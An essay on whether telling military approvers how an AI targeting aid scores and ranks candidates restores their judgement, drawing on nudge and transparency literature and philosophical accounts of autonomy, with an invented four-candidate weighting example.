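# Whether disclosing a targeting aid's ranking logic gives the decision back to the approver

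## How a targeting aid ranks its recommendations, and what could be disclosed

Targeting means deciding whom or what to attack and by what means. A targeting aid is software that uses data to score and sort possible targets, then shows the highest-scoring ones on a screen. The approver, the commander or officer who authorises targets, then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Because the order of a list can sway the person reading it, a common proposal is to tell approvers how the software ranked the targets.

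The usual term in the military literature is "decision support system". According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), such a system can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what an enemy will do, or recommend actions, for instance by nominating targets. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target with no further human input. If a decision aid presents a civilian as a combatant, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it, so Blanchard and Bruun want safeguards to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard that output.

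Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, includes the human's final say in the definition of a decision support system, but it is less clear how much control that gives the human. These systems do not make decisions, but they "directly and often significantly influence" the people who do, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Most military decision support systems are still in research and development, though some have reached the field, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

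### From data to a short list

Staff officers ranked targets long before software did. Under NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, staff rank nominated targets by the commander's intent, objectives and guidance, and the commander then gives final approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes the process in more detail. A targeting team collects nominations from every part of the force, screens them for relevance, ranks them and submits a draft list. Because the force cannot engage every target, the people who nominated one should come to the coordination meeting ready to justify it. When people do the ranking, someone at the meeting can therefore explain why a particular target was chosen.

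In rough outline, targeting software takes raw data from sensors, intercepted communications and databases and turns it into values for each candidate, such as how closely an object in an image resembles a rocket launcher. A formula or a trained model combines these values into a score. The software then sorts the candidates by score, applies a cut-off and displays those that remain. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to the 1970s, when decision support systems relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train models on large volumes of data instead, and at least one reported system, Israel's Lavender, ranks individual people by such a score.

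The ranking logic consists of the inputs, weights, cut-offs and sorting rule that determine which candidates appear and in what order. Somebody chose each of these, or the data from which a model learned them, probably well before the approver used the aid. Blanchard and Bruun observe that decision aids can thereby move part of the targeting decision to the earlier stages of design and development.

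### What position and cut-off do

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a chooser: their order, number and wording, and which of them is preselected. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, introduce the idea with an imaginary school cafeteria, where children take more of the food at the beginning and end of the line and at eye level. The director who sets out the food is a "choice architect" whether or not she wants to be. Trying to give the children what they would pick on their own has no clear meaning, because what they pick depends on the layout. Whoever designs a list of targets is in the same position, because the candidates have to appear in some order.

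A nudge is usually defined as a feature of choice architecture that predictably shifts choices without removing options or much changing incentives. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, finds this definition too loose because plain factual information would satisfy it. In Hansen's revised definition, a nudge works through people's cognitive limits, biases, routines and habits, independently of facts and arguments. This helps separate two ways a ranked list of targets can influence an approver. If the targeting aid is any good, a high score is a reason to look at that candidate. But an approver with time to study only one candidate properly will also tend to choose the one at the top of the screen because of its position. Only the effect of position is a nudge in Hansen's sense, and an approver who follows the order as evidence may be reasoning well.

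A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. If no attack goes ahead until the approver presses a key, the default is no attack, and first place on the list is not a default. Attack would be the default if the screen opened with "approve" already ticked, or if approval took effect when a timer ran out. Still, first place has some of a default's influence. Thaler and colleagues expect people to be more likely to stay with a default when it looks like the normal or recommended course, and the top item in a list of recommendations looks like the recommended course. Wood and colleagues similarly worry that the way a targeting system frames its recommendations may incline people to take them for granted, even when a human formally makes the whole decision.

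Unlike an item's position in the list, a cut-off would constrain even what Thaler and colleagues call an "Econ", the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, who has unlimited attention and ignores anything irrelevant. No amount of care lets a person approve a candidate who is not on the screen. If the approver can scroll down, the cut-off works through effort and looks like a nudge. If the approver cannot, it removes options and is stronger than a nudge. Cases in between are hard to classify. Hansen points out that Thaler and Sunstein do not count hiding sweets in an obscure corner of a supermarket as a nudge, and that nobody has drawn a clear line between an option that is easy to find and one that is not.

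### Four candidates and two weightings

The following example is invented, and simpler than any real system. A decision aid holds three values for each of four candidates. Match confidence is the software's estimate that the candidate really is the kind of target the force is looking for. Importance is the candidate's military value. Urgency reflects how soon the opportunity will pass. All three run from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted sum:

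score = (weight 1 × match confidence) + (weight 2 × importance) + (weight 3 × urgency)

| Candidate | Match confidence | Importance | Urgency | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.775 |

Under the first weighting, the sum for C is 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.18, or 0.71, and the order is C, B, D, A. Under the second weighting, the order is D, A, C, B. If the screen has room for two candidates, an approver sees C and B under the first weighting and D and A under the second, even though the data are identical.

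Both sets of weights are reasonable. A commander whose targets keep getting away has reason to prefer the first, while one who worries most about hitting the wrong thing has reason to prefer the second. A small change in the weights can alter what the screen shows. As the weights move gradually from the first set to the second, D displaces B when the weight on match confidence has risen from 0.50 to only about 0.53, and A displaces C at about 0.63. Nothing on the approver's screen would show that these changes had happened.

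### Six things an approver could be told

A disclosure is a message that tells the chooser something about an influence on the choice. Awareness is the chooser's actual understanding of that influence. A chooser may have it without a disclosure, or may receive a disclosure and not understand it. Demands for "transparency" in a decision aid can refer to at least six very different disclosures: the sorting rule, the weights, the inputs behind one candidate, the candidates that fell below the cut-off, the aid's tested error rate, and the effect of the order itself on choosers.

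Knowing just the sorting rule is of some use to an approver who sees C and B. The software adds up weighted values and shows the two candidates with the highest totals. A sum allows strength in one column to make up for weakness in another, and B is shown even though it has the lowest match confidence of all the candidates. An approver who knows the rule can ask for a different one, such as a minimum match confidence of 0.65, which would replace B with D. The rule also scores each candidate separately. U.S. Air Force doctrine warns that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make a whole group of targets pointless, and a sum of this kind has no term for that effect.

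The weights let the approver compare the software's priorities with the commander's guidance and object to them. A difference of 0.1 in match confidence counts for as much as a difference of 0.25 in urgency under the first weighting, and as much as 0.7 under the second. But an approver who sees only C and B cannot tell, without the hidden candidates' values, that other weights would have put D and A there. A trained model may also have no short list of weights to disclose. Blanchard and Bruun count this opacity, the "black box" problem, among the well-documented limits of military AI.

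Designers more often promise to disclose the inputs behind a single candidate. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires every recommendation to carry a justification traceable to the data sources, so that the decision-maker can validate or reject it. To do that, the approver needs the age and origin of each value as well as the value itself. Suppose C's urgency of 0.9 comes from a report two days old, and fresher information would put it at 0.5. C's score would then drop from 0.71 to 0.63, level with A, and the screen should show B and D. An approver could catch this from the report's date, but not from "urgency: high" alone.

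How much of this checking takes place depends on the time available. Air Force planners of deliberate strikes normally work three or four days ahead, but they may have only minutes for targets that emerge during operations. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an openly fictional walk-through that the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, describes a hurried case. Software rates a town's residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and classes anyone rated seven or above as a member. One man scores exactly seven. The analyst can read his social media posts, contacts and movements but has only three minutes, so he skips part of the evidence and confirms the rating. The story is not evidence of what happens in practice, but it shows how an analyst can have all the inputs disclosed and still review them very thinly.

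Even a careful reading of C's file does not explain why C is on the screen and A is not. The approver also has to know what fell below the cut-off. In the example, the useful facts are that D and A exist, that D missed the screen by 0.025, and that D's identification is far firmer than B's. The approver could then call D up if the software allows it. Otherwise, the disclosure only tells the approver about an option that someone else has already ruled out. The form of the cut-off matters too, because a rule that shows the top two will always fill two places, even when no candidate deserves one, while a rule that shows everyone above a fixed score may show nobody, or hundreds. With hundreds of candidates, no approver can read everything below the cut-off, so a workable disclosure would have to pick out the near misses, which requires another ranking with its own logic.

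A tested error rate helps the approver judge the decision aid as a whole. If one recommendation in ten was wrong in testing, the approver knows roughly how much independent checking the list needs, though not which entries are wrong. Critics often accuse approvers of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendations more than their accuracy warrants, but nobody can judge how much is too much without some measure of that accuracy. A single rate can mislead, however. AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike those they were designed for, so a rate measured on a test range may not hold in a city. Sorting by an error-prone score also tends to lift candidates whose scores happen to be too high, so the top of the list can be less reliable than the average for all candidates.

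Telling approvers about the effect of order differs from the other disclosures because it is about the approver. It would say that people tend to favour what they see first, and that the approver is probably no exception. A warned approver could change procedure by reading the list from the bottom, asking for it in random order, or writing down an assessment of each candidate before looking at the scores. Simply resolving to resist the effect is harder, because the approver would have to know how strong it is to correct for it by the right amount. Thaler and colleagues describe a classroom where Thaler once taught, whose doors opened outwards but had large handles that looked made for pulling. Students leaving early always pulled, and most still did after Thaler explained the mistake to the whole class. A student at a door is not deliberating, but the anecdote does show that a person can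 know about an influence and still act on it.

### Whose decision the approval is

The case for disclosure depends on whose decision an approval is. As a provisional definition, authorship means that a decision is the person's own, so that it rests on their assessment and others can attribute it to them. Philosophers dispute what makes a choice someone's own, but in practice a decision can meet one of these two conditions without the other. Attribution is comparatively easy to secure. NATO doctrine makes commanders responsible for targeting, and the ICRC, in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. A signature is enough to show whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the signatory assessed anything.

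Air Force doctrine gives some idea of what an assessment would contain. Vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Validation covers, among other things, whether an attack is consistent with the law of war, what nearby people and property it could harm, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if it were left alone. The three columns in the invented example cover only the last of these points, and only in part. An approver who adds nothing to the score has therefore not made the assessment the doctrine describes, however well the scoring works.

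Approving C and selecting it over A are separate decisions. An approver who studies C carefully and approves it has made the first decision but not the second, because they never compared C with A. One could argue that this doesn't diminish the approver's decision, since commanders have always relied on staff to narrow their options. That argument has force when the ranking reflects the commander's own priorities, as NATO doctrine intends. It is much weaker when a contractor set the weights or a model learned them, and the commander has never seen them.

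An approver who receives all six disclosures may still accept the top recommendation exactly as often as before. A count of approvals would not show which of three explanations applies. The approver may have examined the ranking logic, found it sound and decided to rely on it, in which case the ranking's continued influence does not threaten the approver's authorship of the decision, and no remedy is needed. The approver may understand the ranking no better than before, in which case the disclosures need to be communicated better. Or the approver may understand the ranking well and try to allow for its influence, but be unable to, in which case the screen needs to be different.

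## What publicity and transparency conditions demand

Most of the philosophical argument about disclosing influences on choice concerns governments and their citizens. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein proposed that officials use choice architecture to help people save for retirement, eat better or register as organ donors. They answered the worry that this is manipulation with a publicity condition from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On their reading, a government must not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its own citizens. Hansen and Jespersen identify two reasons behind this condition in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013). A government with a policy it can't defend risks embarrassment, or worse, if the policy comes to light, and it fails to respect its citizens because it treats them as tools.

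The publicity condition is easy to meet because a government need not disclose anything, provided that it could and would defend the nudge if asked. In the 2021 edition of their book, Thaler and Sunstein write that officials who nudge should be "happy to reveal both their methods and their motives". De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, still read this as requiring officials only to be willing to reveal these things, not to actually reveal them.

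The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) thought willingness was too weak a condition. They wanted governments to tell people about efforts to shape their choices, even when this makes the efforts less effective. Schmidt (2017) explains in *The Power to Nudge* that their concern was control. A driver who fastens a seat belt because the law requires it still makes a constrained choice, while someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message has lost some control over their own evaluations.

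### Announcing a method and showing each use of it

If a government announced that it would fight crime with subliminal messages and was willing to defend the policy, Thaler and Sunstein would still object, because nobody can see or monitor the messages. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, explains the objection by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. A government achieves type interference transparency by announcing that it uses a certain kind of influence. It achieves token interference transparency, or instance transparency for short, if people can also recognise each use as it happens. Viewers who know that the government uses subliminal messages still cannot spot one, whereas a diner in a cafeteria can see that the fruit comes first.

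A ministry that publishes the sentence "our software ranks targets by confidence, importance and urgency" has disclosed a type. Instance transparency would require more. In the invented example above, the approver would have to be able to tell from the screen that C stands above B because C's opportunity will pass sooner. (Without the urgency term, B would lead by 0.57 to 0.53.)

In a cafeteria, full instance transparency might mean a sign beside the food that explains the arrangement and its purpose. Bovens doesn't insist on the sign, because nudges "work best in the dark" and lose force as people learn more about each use. This is a conjecture, which Bovens supports by arguing that nudges often move people through features they would not accept as reasons. Nobody thinks being first in the line is a reason to choose a dish, so people who learn that a dish's position swayed them will try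 to correct for it. Bovens gives the example of buyers who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never buy the same radio a day later. Once somebody points out the inconsistency, they may refuse the radio when they buy the car, or they may decide that it is worth buying the next day as well.

The argument covers only influences that people would disown, so it does not imply that disclosure would change how an approver decides if he takes C's high score as evidence. Hansen and Jespersen also point to nudges that work because people see them, such as the picture of a fly that improves men's aim at a urinal. They suspect that disclosure weakens a nudge mainly when the nudge pushes people towards something they do not want. Experimenters have since tested this, mostly on defaults, and have often found that disclosure reduces the effect very little.

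*Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) gives two possible reasons why disclosing a nudge might make no difference. People may think the nudge serves a legitimate goal, which is unproblematic, or the nudge may be hard to resist even when disclosed, which is worrying. The paper also mentions Sunstein's suggestion that people may not have taken in the disclosure. Any of these three explanations could fit an approver who keeps accepting the top recommendation after the ranking logic is disclosed.

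### How watchful the chooser has to be

Instead of the sign, Bovens asks only that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and the intention behind it, and could blow the whistle if the government oversteps its mandate. Schmidt defends a more exact version, in which it is enough that people can, with reasonable effort, find out about the general method and then infer where someone is using it and why. They need not actually recognise every nudge, since an absent-minded person can miss an obvious one. Schmidt thinks most nudges can pass this test. Few shoppers know how drug approval or car safety rules affect what they can buy, and a reordered cafeteria is easier to understand than either.

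Shoppers can look things up when they like, but an approver may have a deadline. The same screen could therefore pass Schmidt's test for a strike that staff planned over several days and fail it for one that came up minutes ago.

Ivanković and Engelen ask how much watchfulness one can expect of people. A standard based on what an untrained person notices would rule out every nudge that works unseen. Training everybody to notice everything would use up the attention that nudges can save, and it might not work, since careful thinkers are still influenced by how options are framed. Relying on a few expert whistleblowers would leave everyone else dependent on them. Ivanković and Engelen prefer to give people the means to become watchful when it matters, through basic teaching about biases, a public register of nudges and access to expert advice. A military equivalent might be a short course on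 order effects, an internal register of how each decision aid ranks options, and technical staff whom approvers can call.

Their two points about stakes conflict when applied to targeting. For weighty decisions such as buying a house, they think it isn't enough that people can recognise the nudge afterwards. But they would allow a nudge without disclosure where it saves lives, as with fake potholes painted on the road before a dangerous bend. Approving an attack is a weighty decision, and lives depend on it. The potholes are acceptable because everyone already agrees that drivers should slow down there, whereas nobody has settled beforehand that C is a proper target, which is why the force needs an approver. The exception could perhaps excuse a screen that slows every approval down, but not one that favours particular candidates without disclosing it.

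Hansen and Jespersen think the openness a nudge requires depends on whether people deliberate before acting and whether they could work out from the nudge itself what it is for and how it works. "Look right" painted on a London street prompts a deliberate look and hides nothing, so the pedestrian remains responsible. Relaxing music calms airline passengers without any decision on their part, but they can easily tell why it is playing, so the publicity condition and a way to complain are enough. A switch from opt-in to opt-out organ donation works on people who neither deliberate nor notice, so the government should actively announce it and perhaps seek general consent. When a doctor frames the risks of a treatment to steer a patient, the patient deliberates, but from premises the doctor has arranged. Hansen and Jespersen think policymakers should generally avoid such nudges unless the person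 has explicitly consented to that particular use, because otherwise the patient bears full responsibility for a choice that someone else engineered.

A ranked list of targets can come uncomfortably close to the doctor's framing. The approver deliberates, but the order affects where they start, and their signature determines who is responsible. How close the resemblance is depends on whether the approver can see the reasons for the order. Hansen and Jespersen mention ballots with candidates in random order as a fairly neutral alternative. Listing targets randomly would remove the advantage of first place, but if the scores are any good, it would also hide useful evidence unless the screen showed the scores separately.

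### Four meanings of "transparent"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "transparency" for several requirements. De Marco and Douglas begin by distinguishing three kinds of fact that one can be transparent about. Environmental facts describe the setting, for instance that C is at the top of a list with room for two. Effect facts describe how the setting affects people, for instance that first place makes approval of C more likely. Nudger facts describe the intention behind the setting, for instance that someone who knew about this effect put C first to steer the approver.

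A targeting aid may have no nudger fact to disclose. Its designers may have sorted by score because sorted lists are convenient, without intending to steer approvers toward the first item. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, reserves the word "nudge" for intentional influences, so an accidental order effect would not count as one, but it could still change which targets an approver accepts. A condition that protects the approver's judgement therefore has to cover unintended effects. It also has to cover more than these three kinds of fact, since an approver could know all of them and still not know how often the scores are wrong.

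De Marco and Douglas then distinguish four things that transparency about such facts could mean. The last column of the table applies each one to a targeting aid.

| Form of transparency | What it requires | What would satisfy it for a targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | Whoever shapes the choice is able or willing to defend the method publicly | A ranking policy that the ministry could and would defend, even if no approver has read it |
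| Actual disclosure | Whoever shapes the choice tells people about it | For the public, a published policy; for the approver, a briefing or a message on the screen |
| Hypothetical awareness | A watchful chooser could easily come to know the relevant facts | Ranking details that the approver can inspect for each list, with the time and training to use them |
| Actual awareness | The chooser knows the relevant facts | Evidence of understanding, such as a correct account of why C outranks B |

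A published policy satisfies hypothetical disclosure and, as far as the public is concerned, actual disclosure, but it does little for an approver who hasn't read it. De Marco and Douglas make the general point that the people a policy affects become no better able to notice anything when the nudger is ready to defend it or tells someone else about it.

A message counts as actual disclosure to the approver as soon as it appears on the screen, whether or not the approver takes it in. Making the approver click "I have read this" proves little more than that the message was there. Establishing awareness would require asking a question that only a person who understood the ranking could answer, such as what would happen to the order of C and B if urgency no longer counted.

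Hypothetical awareness is the hardest of the four to verify, because it depends on what an approver could easily find out. A designer can point to a button that opens the details, but whether a tired officer could use it in the time available depends on the officer and the shift as much as on the software.

### Whether an approver must notice an influence to resist it

One common argument for transparency starts from resistance. De Marco and Douglas reconstruct it from several writers as follows:

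1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.

It follows that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. The first premise is based on the idea that people keep control of a choice only if they can go against the nudge. Many writers hold a weaker version, in which a nudge that is hard to resist needs a strong justification. The third premise is almost true by definition if "transparent" means hypothetical awareness. If it means disclosure, the premise is false as a general rule, because well-informed people can spot a nudge that nobody has told them about. De Marco and Douglas give the example of Cass Sunstein walking into a cafeteria.

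The second premise draws on Saghai's account of resistance. Saghai considers an influence easy to resist when a person who did not want to do what it favours could oppose it without effort. The person must be able to become aware of the pressure and to inhibit the response it triggers, and nothing in the circumstances may seriously undermine either ability. Saghai says that time pressure, stress, submission to perceived authority, fatigue, anxiety, cognitive load and distraction are what usually undermine them. An approver on a busy night could face most of these. Saghai calls an influence that uses a nudge's methods but is not easy to resist a "behavioural prod", so a ranked list that is a nudge in the morning might become a prod by the end of a long shift.

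De Marco and Douglas think the second premise is false. They describe Jacob, whose employer secretly has unhealthy snacks placed at eye level in the company cafeteria. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for the healthy option and takes it. He seems to have resisted the nudge easily, without knowing about it or being in any position to find out.

Perhaps Jacob resisted nothing, because he felt no pull. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer argues that a nudge is a feature of the environment, and that a person is nudged only when that feature triggers a disposition to decide by a particular heuristic. On this view, Jacob encountered a nudge but was not nudged. De Marco and Douglas anticipate this objection with a second employee, Liliana, who also knows nothing of her employer's plan. The display tempts her, but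 she reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on. One could still insist that real resistance requires an intention to defy the nudge. De Marco and Douglas answer that such resistance would matter little morally. If it mattered a great deal, a faint nudge towards salad would be seriously objectionable merely because diners did not know about it, even if they ignored it easily.

The best reply, I'd suggest, gives up part of the premise.

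Liliana knew nothing of her employer, but she noticed that she was tempted. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, a response to critics, Saghai (2013) describes the first capacity as recognising a conflict between one's goal and one's behaviour, and allows that this recognition can be unconscious. On this account, a person has to register that something is pulling against their aims, but need not know who arranged it or how. This version of the premise is consistent with both cases, but it no longer supports a duty to disclose, because Liliana noticed the temptation without any disclosure.

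Jacob and Liliana both knew what they wanted before they saw the food. Approvers sometimes do too. An approver who will never approve a strike beside a hospital can reject such a candidate wherever it ranks, without knowing the ranking logic. But an approver who first hears of C and B when they appear on the screen has no earlier preference between them, or between C and the hidden A. Saghai's original article says that the test of easy resistance does not apply to people whose preferences an influence creates from nothing, and the later response says only that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. Because the list helped form this approver's view, no conflict between the two alerts the approver to the list's influence.

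Jacob's case is therefore a weaker objection to requiring transparency in targeting than in cafeterias. To choose among candidates, an approver needs either information about how the list was produced or an assessment made before seeing it. But that information may not weaken the ranking's influence. De Marco and Douglas describe an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default and tells them why. Employees may take the disclosure as a credible recommendation and become less likely to opt out. An officer who learns that specialists tested and approved the ranking's weights might likewise defer more to the list, and that deference might be justified.

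### Officers are not citizens

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to leave people better off by their own judgement. That standard has no clear equivalent for an officer approving a target, who is supposed to apply the commander's guidance and the law rather than personal preference. Officers have also joined an organisation in which superiors routinely decide what options they get. Bovens thinks that someone who chooses to work for an openly paternalistic company has little reason to object when it uses the cafeteria to steer their choices. Hansen and Jespersen are stricter, and think an employer who redesigns the cafeteria should tell employees what has changed and why.

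But others besides the officer have an interest in disclosure. A force appoints an approver because it wants a person's judgement on each target. If the order of the list largely determines that judgement, the force doesn't get what it wanted, even if the officer doesn't mind. Commanders, the public and the people near the target all depend on the assessment, so an approver cannot waive disclosure the way a diner can dismiss a nudge towards salad as a private matter.

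Schmidt distinguishes consent from control. People who consent to a power and then lose all say over it do not control it. Someone who gives their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, but can have it back on a day's notice, still controls the partner's power over the cupboard. Control can also be indirect, as when citizens control traffic law through people who act on their behalf. An officer under orders to use a decision aid may not have consented to its weights or had a vote on them. The officer could still have some control, such as a right to question the ranking and get an answer, to have the list sorted differently, or to set it aside. The officer is also part of the chain through which a democratic public controls the use of force. If no one in that chain can examine the ranking logic, the public has little control over it.

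Secrecy changes which disclosures are practical. A civilian government can publish its nudges in a register far more easily than it can notify every diner. A military force can more easily inform its approvers than the public, because it has relatively few approvers and can brief them inside a classified system, while publishing exact weights could help an enemy learn how to score low. The need for secrecy is therefore a poor reason to keep these facts from the approver, even though it is a reason to limit what the public learns.

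A single briefing at the start of a deployment would still disclose only the type of influence. Hansen and Jespersen reject general consent for nudges that steer deliberate choices because people are usually responsible for particular actions. An approver takes responsibility for one target at a time, so by that reasoning the approver should be able to see how the ranking logic produced each list.

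## Whether knowing about an influence makes the choice one's own

Suppose an approver can see exactly how the ranking logic produced a list, and still approves the top candidate about as often as before. Whether the decision is now the approver's own depends on which test of authorship is applied. Some philosophers ask whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection. Others ask whether the decision responds to reasons, or whether the person could easily have decided differently. Disclosure would have to achieve something different to meet each test.

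### Endorsing the influence

Dworkin (1981) argues in *The Concept of Autonomy* that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and that identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin's condition of "procedural independence", under which nothing may make the process of identifying "in some way alien to the individual". An officer who has studied a ranking's weights and is content to follow them seems to qualify as autonomous, but one who is content because a training course discouraged every question about them probably doesn't.

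Harry Frankfurt explained identification through desires about desires, in an influential 1971 essay that appears in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). An addict has a first-order desire for a drug. He may also have a second-order volition, a desire about which first-order desire should move him to act. An unwilling addict wants a different desire to move him, and takes the drug against his will. A "wanton" addict doesn't care which desire moves him. A willing addict is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded. The craving would move him whatever he thought of it, so his will is outside his control, but Frankfurt holds that he has made that will his own and takes the drug freely.

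An approver could relate to a ranked list in the same way. A target's top ranking might sway her whatever she thought of that influence, but if she has examined the ranking logic and wants it to guide her, her approvals are her own by Frankfurt's standard. On this view, disclosure matters because she can't take a stance on an influence she doesn't know about, and it matters for that reason even if it doesn't weaken the influence at all.

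The approver's endorsement would not excuse the people who built the ranking. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He thinks both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible, and compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment.

Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) adds the history of a desire to the account. It sets three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance did not result from factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

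In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman puts the test in terms of alienation. A revolutionary discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. But a person who thinks her upbringing was too strict may still accept the character it gave her, and then the character is hers. The test is her attitude to the result in light of its history, and disapproving of the history isn't enough to put her autonomy in question. An approver could likewise think that a contractor should never have set the weights, and still stand by her preference for C over B.

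Applying the test to targeting takes it further than Christman did. The 1991 article is mostly about preferences and leaves open whether the model covers beliefs, but an approver's conclusion that C is a proper target is largely a belief.

If the extension works, disclosure doesn't create authorship. Christman's test depends on whether the approver would have accepted the weights had she known about them, so telling her about them doesn't change whether she passes. If she would have rejected them, telling her only reveals that she fails. Christman also requires that autonomous people be able to alter traits they feel alienated from, so she must be able to drop the preference. He describes an unwilling addict who isn't autonomous because he can't resist the craving, even though he sees everything that is wrong with his life.

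Endorsing a choice after disclosure does not settle whether it is one's own either. The philosopher Robert Young proposed in 1980 that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning what produced it, which is close to what an experiment on disclosure checks. Christman replied that conditioning could be strong enough to produce that identification too, even after the person knows the source. Watson makes a related objection to Frankfurt, arguing that a desire about desires is only one more desire, with no special authority, and that the citizens of *Brave New World* might want to have exactly the desires that somebody gave them. Watson admits that his own theory has trouble with such cases.

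Conditioning of this kind is extreme, but a milder version could arise in an ordinary headquarters. An officer who has used one decision aid for a year may have learned what a good target looks like from the candidates it ranked highest. If so, the ranking logic will match her judgement when she reads it, and would have done so with almost any weights. Her endorsement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if she had formed her standards without the aid.

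### Responding to reasons

Frankfurt places no restriction on why people endorse their desires, and allows that they may do so capriciously and irresponsibly. An approver who endorsed the ranking because she liked the colour of the screen could therefore meet his conditions. Watson, by contrast, argues that freedom can't be understood apart from practical judgement, a person's judgement about what is worth doing. In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) distinguishes formal accounts, which are based only on the structure of a person's attitudes or the procedure that formed them, from normative-capacity accounts, which also require an ability to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to a choice. *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, which cites Susan Wolf's *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), discusses an approach on which governing oneself always depends on being able to govern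 oneself well.

One can test for this kind of sensitivity by changing one thing at a time. If a two-day-old report replaces the fresh one behind C's urgency, the approver should become less keen on C. If C and B swap places on the screen but their files stay the same, her view of them should not change, unless she has reason to think position carries information.

Disclosure bears on that exception because the approver learns from it whether first place is evidence, and of what. If she learns that the list runs from the firmest identification to the weakest, she gains a reason to favour the top candidate, and someone who responds to reasons should then follow the order. If she learns that it runs by file number, she loses a reason she may have thought she had, and should ignore the order.

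An approver could also sincerely endorse a way of choosing that ignored the law and the commander's guidance. The choice might be hers in Frankfurt's sense, but it wouldn't be the assessment the force appointed her to make.

### Being able to decide otherwise

The third account concerns control over the outcome. By Saghai's test, a person subject to an influence keeps that control when she could easily avoid doing what it favours if she did not want to do it. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, place influences that pass the test between rational persuasion, which only offers reasons, and coercion, which uses threats. They think that avoiding a nudge takes knowledge of it, attention and self-restraint. De Marco and Douglas dispute the need for knowledge, but even if it is needed, disclosure does not supply the attention or self-restraint.

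The words "if she did not want to" also need careful reading. An approver with a working "reject" button could reject C if she wanted to, both before and after disclosure. Philosophers have long disputed claims of this form, as Watson's introduction explains. On one analysis, "I could have done otherwise" means "I would have done otherwise if I had chosen to". Critics answer that this is not enough if the person was unable to choose otherwise. Watson imagines staying dressed only because of a phobia about self-exposure. No one would stop him from undressing, but we would doubt that he was able to.

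A ranked list is a far weaker influence than a phobia, but it raises the same difficulty because it may affect what the approver wants to press while leaving the button unchanged. She always had control over the outcome in the narrow sense. But people who call for disclosure hope to give her back control over the judgement she forms before pressing. She has that control if she can give the ranking as much weight as she thinks it deserves, including none.

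### What a persisting effect would prove

If approvers keep following the list after its ranking logic is disclosed, this does not prove that they still lack control. Approvers who had regained control would stop only if they wanted to, and people who are free to ignore a recommendation often take it.

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, give an empirical reason to take this seriously. They ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, where people tend to stay with the default. They concluded that people do this partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. An employee who stays in a pension plan may have inferred that whoever set it up thinks it a good idea. Her inference may be mistaken, but it involves some thought. An explanation that confirms the inference gives her no reason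 to leave, as in De Marco and Douglas's pension example.

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy (2019) argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, often in the form of implicit testimony that an option is good. Critics and supporters of nudges mostly agree, by contrast, that nudges bypass reasoning. Levy's view supports a general defence of nudges, since nobody calls a choice irrational merely because it depended on a recommendation. So if approvals change with the order, that alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

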